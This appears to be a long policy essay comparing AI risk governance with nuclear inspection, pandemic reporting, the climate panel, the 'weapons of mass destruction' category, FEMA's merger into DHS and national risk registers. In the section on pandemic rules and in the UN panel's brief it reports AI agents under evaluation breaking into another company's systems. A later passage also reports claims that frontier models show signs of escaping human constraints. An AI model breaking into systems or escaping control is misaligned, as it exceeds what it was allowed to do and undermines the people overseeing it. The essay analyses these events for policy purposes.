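The summit is the strongest case for a direct effect. The British government announced it eight days after the statement and cited the experts' warning. But it also cited the G7 talks and the meeting with the executives, and it wanted to present Britain as a leader in AI after leaving the European Union. Planning documents from before 30 May would show whether a summit was already planned, but the government doesn't appear to have published any. The statement could plausibly have brought the announcement forward or made extreme risks more prominent on the agenda. It is much less plausible that it produced the taskforce's funding or the AI Act.

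The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war did not make Britain regulate AI. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government's approach as "keenly light touch" the day after the statement. Five months later, Sunak said the answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. Binding treaties cover both nuclear weapons and disease outbreaks, so he had accepted the comparison as a reason for attention but not for similar rules.

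### Nuclear inspection

Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted a statement that names pandemics and nuclear war, then proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the statement doesn't mention climate change. Only Guterres favoured an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which deals with nuclear risks, one of the two dangers the statement names.

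The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find, using the same sum a shopkeeper uses for stock:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

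If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 507 kg, then 3 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Even for plutonium, this accounting has limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can also miss whatever a government doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared sites.

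Inspectors could count advanced AI chips in much the same way. Only a few factories make them, and training the largest models takes thousands of chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so the sum above would show nothing missing.

A limit on computing power also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and adds duties for its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, matching a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold, but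 it would have to keep doing so.

Another difference is that the IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which own or license every reactor, while private companies build most of the leading AI models. Governments could license those companies, so an AI agency could still follow the IAEA's approach. The bigger problem is that the agency would have to inspect the United States and China above all, because their companies build the most capable models. Both are among the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require those states to open their weapons programmes to inspectors.

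As far as the public record shows, no government has proposed a treaty to create such an agency in the three and a half years since Guterres spoke. He had said that only member states could create one, and he had praised the IAEA for its expertise and "limited" regulatory functions, not its inspections. In July 2023 he named it to the Security Council as one of three possible models, along with the climate panel and the International Civil Aviation Organization, according to the United Nations text of his speech. His AI advisory body considered an agency in its 2024 final report but did not recommend one at that stage.

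Governments have tried requiring declarations alone. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Pandemic rules

The main international rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, rely on governments to report them. A government that detects an unusual health event must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if at least two of these conditions are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.

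This could carry over to AI quite well, because it doesn't require counting anything or defining a dangerous model in advance. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under an AI version of the four questions, the incident would count as unexpected, and it had already spread from one organisation to another, so OpenAI would have had to report it even if the damage was slight. No worldwide duty of this kind exists, but a 2025 California law requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

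The pandemic rules also show that duties to report often fail because reporting can hurt whoever reports. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A company that reports an AI incident can similarly expect lawsuits and lost customers, so a reporting duty needs either protection for those who report or penalties for those who don't.

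Sharing samples is harder to copy. Laboratories around the world send influenza viruses to a common network, and manufacturers use them to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement that manufacturers who use the network must give something back, such as vaccines or money. The closest AI equivalent is a developer giving a government laboratory access to a model before its release. Sunak boasted in October 2023 that companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access". But a model, unlike a virus sample, is a company's product and may be its most valuable asset. A leaked copy could also be dangerous, though developers can reduce that risk by letting testers use a model without giving them the file.

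British officials modelled their April AI taskforce on the country's COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, with a small group of government and industry experts, an outside chair and a direct line to the prime minister. They copied a way of working quickly, and did so before the risk statement came out. The taskforce became the core of the AI Safety Institute.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and reports to governments. It can't inspect power stations or issue fines. Governments negotiate emissions cuts under a separate treaty. This is the easiest of the three models to copy for AI because governments give up little by adopting it, and they have now built two versions of it.

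A report on the state of AI science grew out of Sunak's proposal. Countries at Bletchley backed it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. It became the International AI Safety Report, which was published in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026.

The second is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In a profile for the UN's Washington office, Minkara traces it to a recommendation from Guterres's advisory body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget. UN staff support it "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions.

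It also confined the panel, which Guterres's advisers had recommended, to non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore can't assess AI in nuclear command, one of the clearest links between AI and nuclear war. Guterres himself had warned an arms control conference in June 2024 that AI multiplies the threat of nuclear war, according to The Guardian's *Guterres warns humanity on ‘knife’s edge’ as AI raises nuclear war threat* (2024).

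In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the AI panel with its predecessors. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, and governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. This process is slow, but it makes the reports hard for those governments to disown. The AI panel reports every year and works independently of governments. This suits a fast-moving technology but gives governments less reason to feel bound by the panel's findings. Oweke adds that the panel's founding resolution didn't set out how it should decide its procedures, and that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

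The panel's composition matters because the companies that built the most capable AI models hold much of the evidence about them, and the panel has no power to demand it. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the temperature of the sea without an oil company's permission.

The United States opposed the panel from the start. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no, the United Nations reported. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Guterres hoped the panel would help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination", as Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* quotes him. That is difficult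 if the country with many of the leading developers rejects the panel's authority.

The panel has still worked quickly, first meeting in March and publishing a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that it might be too late to act by the time the evidence was clear.

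In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. A body on the climate panel's timetable could not have assessed an incident within a season. But Oweke points out that these faster briefs get less scrutiny than the annual reports.

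### National institutes

The AI safety institutes are the main bodies governments have built that follow none of the three models. They test AI systems, often before release, and develop testing methods. They depend on developers' cooperation and generally can't stop a release, so they are closer to a crash-test laboratory than to a regulator.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Leaders at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to launch an international network of them, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

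Governments have kept their AI safety institutes but mostly dropped the word "safety". Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the US government then turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name that December and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The new names don't necessarily change what researchers test, but they suggest that governments found testing easier to defend as national security or industrial policy than as protection against extinction.

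### How officials argue in 2026

The extinction warnings of September 2026 mostly concerned AI alone, whereas the 2023 signatories had used pandemics and nuclear war to explain how seriously to take AI. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. One of them, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI centre, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. The dispute was about whether the people building AI were right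 about their own systems.

By then, several executives had also endorsed slowing AI development. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that this had intensified the debate over how plausible doomsday scenarios were.

President Trump's position changed over the same weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.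 He announced the task force within three weeks of calling the danger a hoax, so a new institution is poor evidence of what a government believes about extinction. His main point of comparison was China rather than another kind of catastrophe.

In China, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party may not adopt every argument in the journal as policy, but it is unlikely to publish one like this by accident. Earlier that month, China's planning agency had said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

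UN officials have largely stopped using the joint comparison too. When the panel published its preliminary report in July, Guterres urged governments not to wait, citing the speed of AI and the lack of shared rules (United Nations, 2026). In September Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Those comparisons give regulators practices to adopt, which the 2023 statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics did not. Lu added that the same practices might not be enough for more capable AI.

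The clearest exception comes from Australia. On 21 May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Treasury portfolio, gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He called superintelligence and bioterrorism a "deadly duo" and named nuclear escalation as another danger that no country could guard against alone. He chose the two partly because they account for about three-quarters of Toby Ord's estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe this century.

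Unlike the 2023 statement, Leigh's lecture explains what the grouped dangers have in common. He writes the chance of extinction as a function of two quantities:

extinction risk = f(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the stock of dangerous capability and *D* is the capacity to defend against it, so the risk rises with *A* and falls with *D*. He argues that in both AI and biotechnology, companies and states get most of the reward for raising *A*, while the benefit of raising *D* spreads to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. Markets and governments therefore spend too little on *D*. He discusses the remedies separately, with alignment research and model testing for AI, and DNA screening and disease surveillance for engineered pathogens.

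Leigh also used a pandemic as a benchmark for spending, which neither Sunak nor von der Leyen had done. He cited the economist Charles Jones, who put spending to limit deaths from Covid-19 at around 4% of GDP and argued that significant spending on existential risk should therefore not seem fanciful. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, and in his baseline version the worthwhile amount is above 8%. Leigh committed no money and said he did not aim to advocate a single policy.

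Nobody appears to have counted how often officials compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war in 2023 and how often they do so now. A simple way to find out would be to search parliamentary records for speeches that mention extinction from AI and sort them by whether they also name another danger.

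## What happened when governments grouped unlike dangers before?

Long before anyone proposed new bodies for AI, governments grouped unlike dangers under a phrase ("weapons of mass destruction"), in a department (the US Department of Homeland Security) and in official lists of national risks. Officials acted on these groupings for years, so there is a record of what followed.

### Weapons of mass destruction

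In 1948, a United Nations commission grouped nuclear, chemical, biological and radioactive weapons as "weapons of mass destruction", along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. But until around the 1991 Gulf War, people who used the phrase almost always meant nuclear weapons, according to Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011). The phrase then became a common political label, and Bill Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy used the abbreviation "WMD" 31 times.

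The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (1998) argued in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* for dropping the category, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ in how much they destroy, whether anyone can defend against them, and what the law allows.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | Up to a million times the explosive power of an ordinary payload | Perhaps as deadly as nuclear weapons by weight, if the attacker can spread the agent widely | Less deadly by weight, by many orders of magnitude |
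| Defence | Almost none | Masks, and vaccines if the defender knows the strain | Masks and protective clothing |
| Law in 1998 | Five states could keep them | Banned | Banned |

In the Second World War, British defences shot down about one in ten attacking aircraft. At that rate, a German unit would have had 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its aircraft left after ten raids. Those losses were enough to wear the attackers down, and London survived. The same success rate would not protect London against large nuclear warheads, because a single one that got through would destroy the city.

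Panofsky feared that the shared label made the weaker weapons seem comparable to nuclear ones. If a chemical weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction, a nuclear threat can look like a proportionate response to it. But the United States had promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that had none, and breaking that promise would have given those countries a reason to want their own.

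Panofsky also thought the label hid the largest danger. In February 1998 the United States came close to attacking Iraq over its weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already concluded that the nuclear programme was no longer active, so the open questions were about chemical and biological weapons, but American officials kept referring to "weapons of mass destruction". Russia objected to the threats, and Panofsky believed an attack could have ended the chance that its parliament would ratify START II, a treaty to cut both countries' nuclear arsenals. In terms of the rule *p* × *s* × *r*, he was accusing his government of risking progress on the danger with the highest *s* to address a smaller one.

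The main defence of the category is that it helps build shared rules. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" from orbit, so diplomats did not have to negotiate over each kind. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The category also gives campaigners an argument, since a ban on nuclear weapons is easier to imagine once chemical and biological weapons are banned. Panofsky himself thought that the benefits of extending the ban to nuclear weapons appeared to outweigh the risks. *The 1996 ICJ Opinion and the Legality of Nuclear Weapons* (1998), a letter in Arms Control Today, objected that he had made nuclear weapons sound more lawful than they were, because the International Court of Justice had found their use generally illegal.

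The strongest bans, though, came from treating the weapons separately. In 1968 Britain proposed splitting biological from chemical weapons because joint negotiations had stalled. Countries agreed on a biological treaty by 1972. The chemical treaty took until 1993 and needed an elaborate inspection system, which the biological treaty still lacks.

#### Iraq

Fidler (2004) recounts in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction dominated the international security agenda from September 2002 until the invasion of March 2003. Paul Wolfowitz, then the US deputy defence secretary, later said that officials had chosen them as the core reason for war because they were "the one issue that everyone could agree on". A broad category makes such agreement easier. Someone worried about nerve gas and someone worried about a nuclear bomb could support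 the same sentence, much as people with very different estimates of AI risk could sign the 2023 statement.

Shortly before the Iraq war, Bremer Mærli (2003) argued that only nuclear devices deserved to be called weapons of mass destruction, and noted that inspectors had neutralised Iraq's nuclear programme by December 1998. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

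The invasion of Iraq probably didn't depend on the label "weapons of mass destruction". Officials also made specific claims about Iraqi uranium and aluminium tubes, and the intelligence on chemical and biological weapons was wrong too. More exact language would not have corrected that intelligence, but it might have weakened the case for war. Iraq had used poison gas on a large scale in the 1980s without provoking an invasion, which suggests that chemical weapons alone would have persuaded fewer people.

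In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, dropped the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" from its reference book on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of “WMD”*, explained that the phrase confused officials and the public and justified policies that more precise language would not support.

#### Fentanyl

American criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" much more broadly than the UN does, and includes ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using such a weapon for home-made bombs that killed three people.

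On 15 December 2025, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, a weapon of mass destruction. His order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and gives two milligrams as a lethal dose. By that figure a kilogram contains 500,000 lethal doses, but as Panofsky warned about biological agents, a weapon also has to reach its victims. Fentanyl can be used as a weapon. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing related drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. But most of the tens of thousands of Americans whom fentanyl kills each year die from taking it as a drug, often without knowing they are taking it.

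The new category brought different officials into the response. Trump told the defence secretary and the attorney general to decide whether the threat justified military help for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) that this could lead to militarised policing, and said that overdoses call for public health measures instead. Beck noted in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) that the order came during a controversy over American military strikes on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs. The strikes had begun months earlier, so the label can't have caused them, though it may have made them easier to defend.

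"AI risk" could stretch in the same way, because it can mean anything from a deepfake to extinction. A politician could use the comparison with nuclear war to justify emergency powers over a minor harm. No government appears to have used the 2023 statement this way, and the statement has no legal force and names extinction specifically. But the older category has already entered AI policy. Developers often test whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and treat these as one kind of risk. Panofsky's objection applies here too, because a model's advice could take someone much further towards a pathogen than towards a nuclear bomb, which also needs plutonium or enriched uranium.

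### Homeland Security and the disaster agency

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. One was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which the government had created in 1979 to combine disaster planning and response in one agency.

FEMA had long followed the all-hazards approach, which means planning for many kinds of disaster through one shared body, register or set of capacities. As an example, an expert told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that responding to the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September had meant dealing with a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. Emergency crews already knew how to handle all of these.

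GAO published *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* in 2005, seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted from local emergency services were useful for both terrorism and other disasters. These included all 21 capabilities for responding to an emergency and all three for recovery. The five for prevention applied only to terrorism, since intelligence can't prevent natural disasters such as hurricanes.

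The money was less evenly shared. These are the department's main grants to police, fire and other emergency services:

| Financial year | Terrorism grants | All-hazards grants | Terrorism's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $130 million | $103 million | 56% |
| 2005 | $2,385 million | $960 million | 71% |
| 2006 (proposed) | $2,640 million | $720 million | 79% |

All-hazards grants grew ninefold between 2001 and 2005, so money was not simply moved from them to terrorism grants. They made up a smaller share of a much larger total, and about three-quarters of the all-hazards money in 2005 was for fire departments. The 2006 proposal looks more like crowding out, because it would have cut all-hazards grants by a quarter and raised terrorism grants by 11%.

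Terrorist attacks also made up 12 of the 15 planning scenarios that officials used to work out which capabilities the country needed. The department said it had not ranked the scenarios by risk. But if planners tend to give each item on a list equal attention, as people did in the experiments on partition dependence, terrorism would get about 80% of their attention.

#### What the Katrina inquiries found

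Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. The House of Representatives' inquiry, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), gave examples of how the focus on terrorism had affected preparations. Terry Ebbert, the city's director of homeland security, had asked to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues and was refused. Alabama ran or joined about 50 training exercises a year, and federal funding rules required almost all of them to include a terrorist threat, although state officials thought natural disasters were much more likely.

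FEMA itself was short of people. About 500 of its roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were only acting. It had once kept a hand-picked national response team of about 125 people who trained together, but money for the teams ran out after 2002. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field coordinators warned their director that the teams were unprepared. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, the head of the state emergency managers' association told Congress that if a hurricane season like that of 2004 came in five years' time, "we will fail the way we are going".

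In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general, Richard Skinner, also concluded that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina (WUNC, *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina*, 2006).

#### The evidence on the other side

The department disputed part of this account. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, claimed that the merger had cost the agency 14.8% of its basic operating budget. The department's finance chief replied that most of the money had either moved with the work it paid for or been left over from earlier projects, such as security for the 2002 Winter Olympics. Officials also pointed out that grants in 2004 had paid for more than $1 billion of equipment useful in any disaster, including $925 million for radios and other systems that let agencies talk to each other.

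Emergency communications systems are a good example of what grouping can achieve, because police and fire crews need them in a flood as much as after a bombing. They helped less than they might have during Hurricane Katrina because the storm knocked out many communications networks altogether.

The House inquiry also found that FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever, and that its system might have coped with a smaller disaster. FEMA had already performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was an independent agency. The attacks of 2001 would have turned Washington's attention to terrorism wherever FEMA sat in the government.

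The merger put FEMA under a homeland security secretary who could take programs away from it. In 2003 the first secretary, Tom Ridge, moved most grants for state and local governments to an office with a law enforcement background. Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, objected that separating preparation from response would damage both, but Ridge overruled him.

After Katrina, Congress considered whether to make FEMA independent again. The Senate's inquiry recommended abolishing it and building a replacement inside the Department of Homeland Security, according to Domestic Preparedness' *Hurricane Katrina*. Congress instead kept FEMA in the department and passed a 2006 law that returned many of its lost functions, barred the secretary from reorganising it, and made its head the president's main adviser on emergencies.

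Skinner, who had blamed the focus on terrorism in 2006, later defended the merger. In *Statement of Richard L. Skinner* (2009), he told Congress that FEMA could now call on the rest of the department, and that 366 airport security staff had helped it hand out supplies after the hurricanes of 2008. Joint exercises with the Coast Guard had risen from 13 in the four years before the merger to 59 in the four years after. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Support for Keeping FEMA in DHS Grows* reported that eight organisations of emergency workers also wanted FEMA to stay. This evidence suggests that the lack of protection for FEMA's staff and functions did more harm than the merger itself, but it doesn't prove that the new arrangement worked. The exercises might have increased anyway after 2001 and Katrina, and the 2008 storms were less destructive.

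The case is more a warning about a joint office for catastrophic risks than about a joint statement, because the 2023 statement gave nobody the power to move staff from one danger to another. If a government created such an office, the danger with the most recent scare would probably take priority, as terrorism did in 2003. In late 2026 that could well be AI, which would leave pandemic planners in FEMA's position.

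### National risk registers

The UK government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The *National Risk Register 2026*, released in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks and scenarios and places most of them on a grid by likelihood and impact.

In December 2022, five months before the statement, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which called for a broader kind of assessment. The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies. It required the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. The department commissioned RAND to do the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI as the emerging technology.

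| Danger | UK register, 2026 | RAND's assessment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Catastrophic impact, 5–25% likely within five years | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little evidence on engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | One step below catastrophic, but only for a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% |
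| AI | A "chronic" risk, outside the grid | Likelihood "deeply uncertain" |

#### How Britain classifies AI

The UK government defines an acute risk as a sudden event, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and a chronic risk as one that weakens the economy, security or way of life over years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI and climate change among 26 chronic risks. The government's risk register therefore does not rank AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

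In August 2023, two months after Sunak repeated the statement's comparison, the government published its first register since the statement. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, officials warned in the register that AI could spread misinformation or make the British economy less competitive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, noted that it did not list AI among the acute risks. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include a loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department had its own AI risk register. The new register, published that July, added seven risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making cyber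 attacks more sophisticated and more common, so AI appears in the register mainly as something that makes other dangers worse.

The planning method also excludes extinction. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. This makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but the argument for giving extinction priority depends on those extremes.

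A high place in the register hasn't guaranteed good preparation either. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top for more than a decade, yet in 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government has also spent heavily on testing AI models, although AI isn't on the grid. Spending seems to depend on ministers' interest at least as much as on the register.

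#### What RAND compared

Willis and colleagues described the possible consequences, the causes and the quality of the evidence for each of their six dangers, but didn't rank them. They compared the dangers by how far the harm would spread and how well researchers understand it. This avoids false precision, but it gives a budget official no value for *p* in *p* × *s* × *r*.

One of their recommendations could put AI at a disadvantage. They advised governments to develop plans for a danger once there is adequate evidence about it, and to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. They found little evidence or rigorous modelling for AI, so it would get research first and plans later. (They also recommended adapting plans to uncertainty that research can't remove, which would allow earlier action.)

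The Act also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a global catastrophe, to be added to federal disaster plans. Congress doesn't appear to have created a dedicated budget for it.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

A grid like Britain's is called a risk matrix. In a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

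This example uses three invented risks and two of the British likelihood bands, 1–5% and 5–25%. "Catastrophic" here means more than 1,000 deaths, with no upper limit.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 5–25%, catastrophic |
| B | 24% | 50,000 | 12,000 | 5–25%, catastrophic |
| C | 4% | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1–5%, catastrophic |

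A and B share a cell, although B is 100 times as large. C would look less urgent than A because it is in a lower likelihood band, although its expected death toll is 33 times as high. Cox found that matrices do worst when rarer events are more harmful, and he thought they could then be worse than choosing at random. Extinction is the extreme example, since it would share the top severity band with an event that killed 1,001 people.

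For the British grid, officials also estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, but that of deliberate attacks over two. An attack with a 4% chance over two years has about a 10% chance over five, so a flood with the same yearly risk would be one column further along.

The real register also puts a nuclear miscalculation abroad in the same cell as heatwaves and major floods. This may be reasonable for someone planning for the effects on Britain, but it doesn't show which of these dangers the world should work hardest to prevent.

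Emergency planners mostly need to know which events to prepare for, and a rough matrix is enough for that. Each of the two likelihood bands above spans a factor of five, but for many risks no one can justify a narrower estimate. A matrix is not enough for dividing a budget, because even a perfect one would show only *p* and *s*. Cox objected that spending should also depend on *r*, the amount of risk each measure would remove.

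The 2023 statement is cruder than any of these grids, because it has only one cell, "global priority".

### What AI could share with the other two

The GAO's audit suggests that dangers can share a response more easily than they can share prevention. Willis and colleagues listed measures that fit the same pattern:

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it less likely | Build safer systems, or pause until safety rules exist | Reduce activities that cause outbreaks, and vaccinate | Lower tensions and reduce arsenals |
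| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Develop medicines faster and communicate better | Store food and medicine, and plan for government to continue |

The three dangers have almost nothing in common in the first row. In the second row, pandemics and nuclear war could share quite a lot, such as medical stockpiles and ways of reaching the public. Willis and colleagues left AI out because nobody knew what form an AI catastrophe would take.

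That was probably too pessimistic even in 2024. If an AI system helps someone release a pathogen, hospitals need the same supplies as in any other outbreak. If it helps someone cut off the electricity, emergency services need the same generators and radios as after a storm. British officials already plan for such "common consequences" regardless of the cause. An all-hazards system therefore covers many of the catastrophes that AI could contribute to. It helps much less against an AI system that has escaped human control, because most of the work has to be done beforehand and requires people who understand the models.

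A government could therefore pay for stockpiles and emergency communications jointly, and assign a separate office to prevent each danger. If those offices had to answer to one minister, the law Congress passed after Katrina offers a model for protecting each office's staff and budget from the others.

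## Can dangers be listed together without suggesting they are equal?

In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet listed malicious AI and nuclear war alongside smoking, air pollution and obesity. It then estimated the harm from all 17 threats in a single unit, so a government can learn far more from its list than from the 2023 statement. Little of the extra detail reached the headlines.

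### One unit for 17 threats

Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, chaired the Commission. They looked for the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) quotes Kanem calling this definition "deliberately inclusive", which is why the list includes obesity and poor education alongside nuclear war. AI seems to have been added later. When Murray described the project in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, IHME (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and drug-resistant infections, but not AI.

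The unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

Dying at 60 instead of 85 counts as 25 lost years, and living for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3 counts as three.

The session page for the launch in Berlin, the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, gives the full name of the measure as cumulative expected amenable DALYs from 2025 to 2100. "Expected" means weighted by probability, and "amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss. For each threat the Commission modelled two futures and took the difference:

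avoidable DALYs = expected DALYs in the worst plausible future − expected DALYs in the best

Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, describes how the Commission arranged the results. Malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine form a separate top level because of their "extinction potential". The other 15 are major catastrophic threats, each with more than 1 billion avoidable DALYs. Most coverage gave no DALY figures for the top level, but Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports them:

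| Threat | Level | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Major catastrophic | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | Major catastrophic | 16.1 billion |
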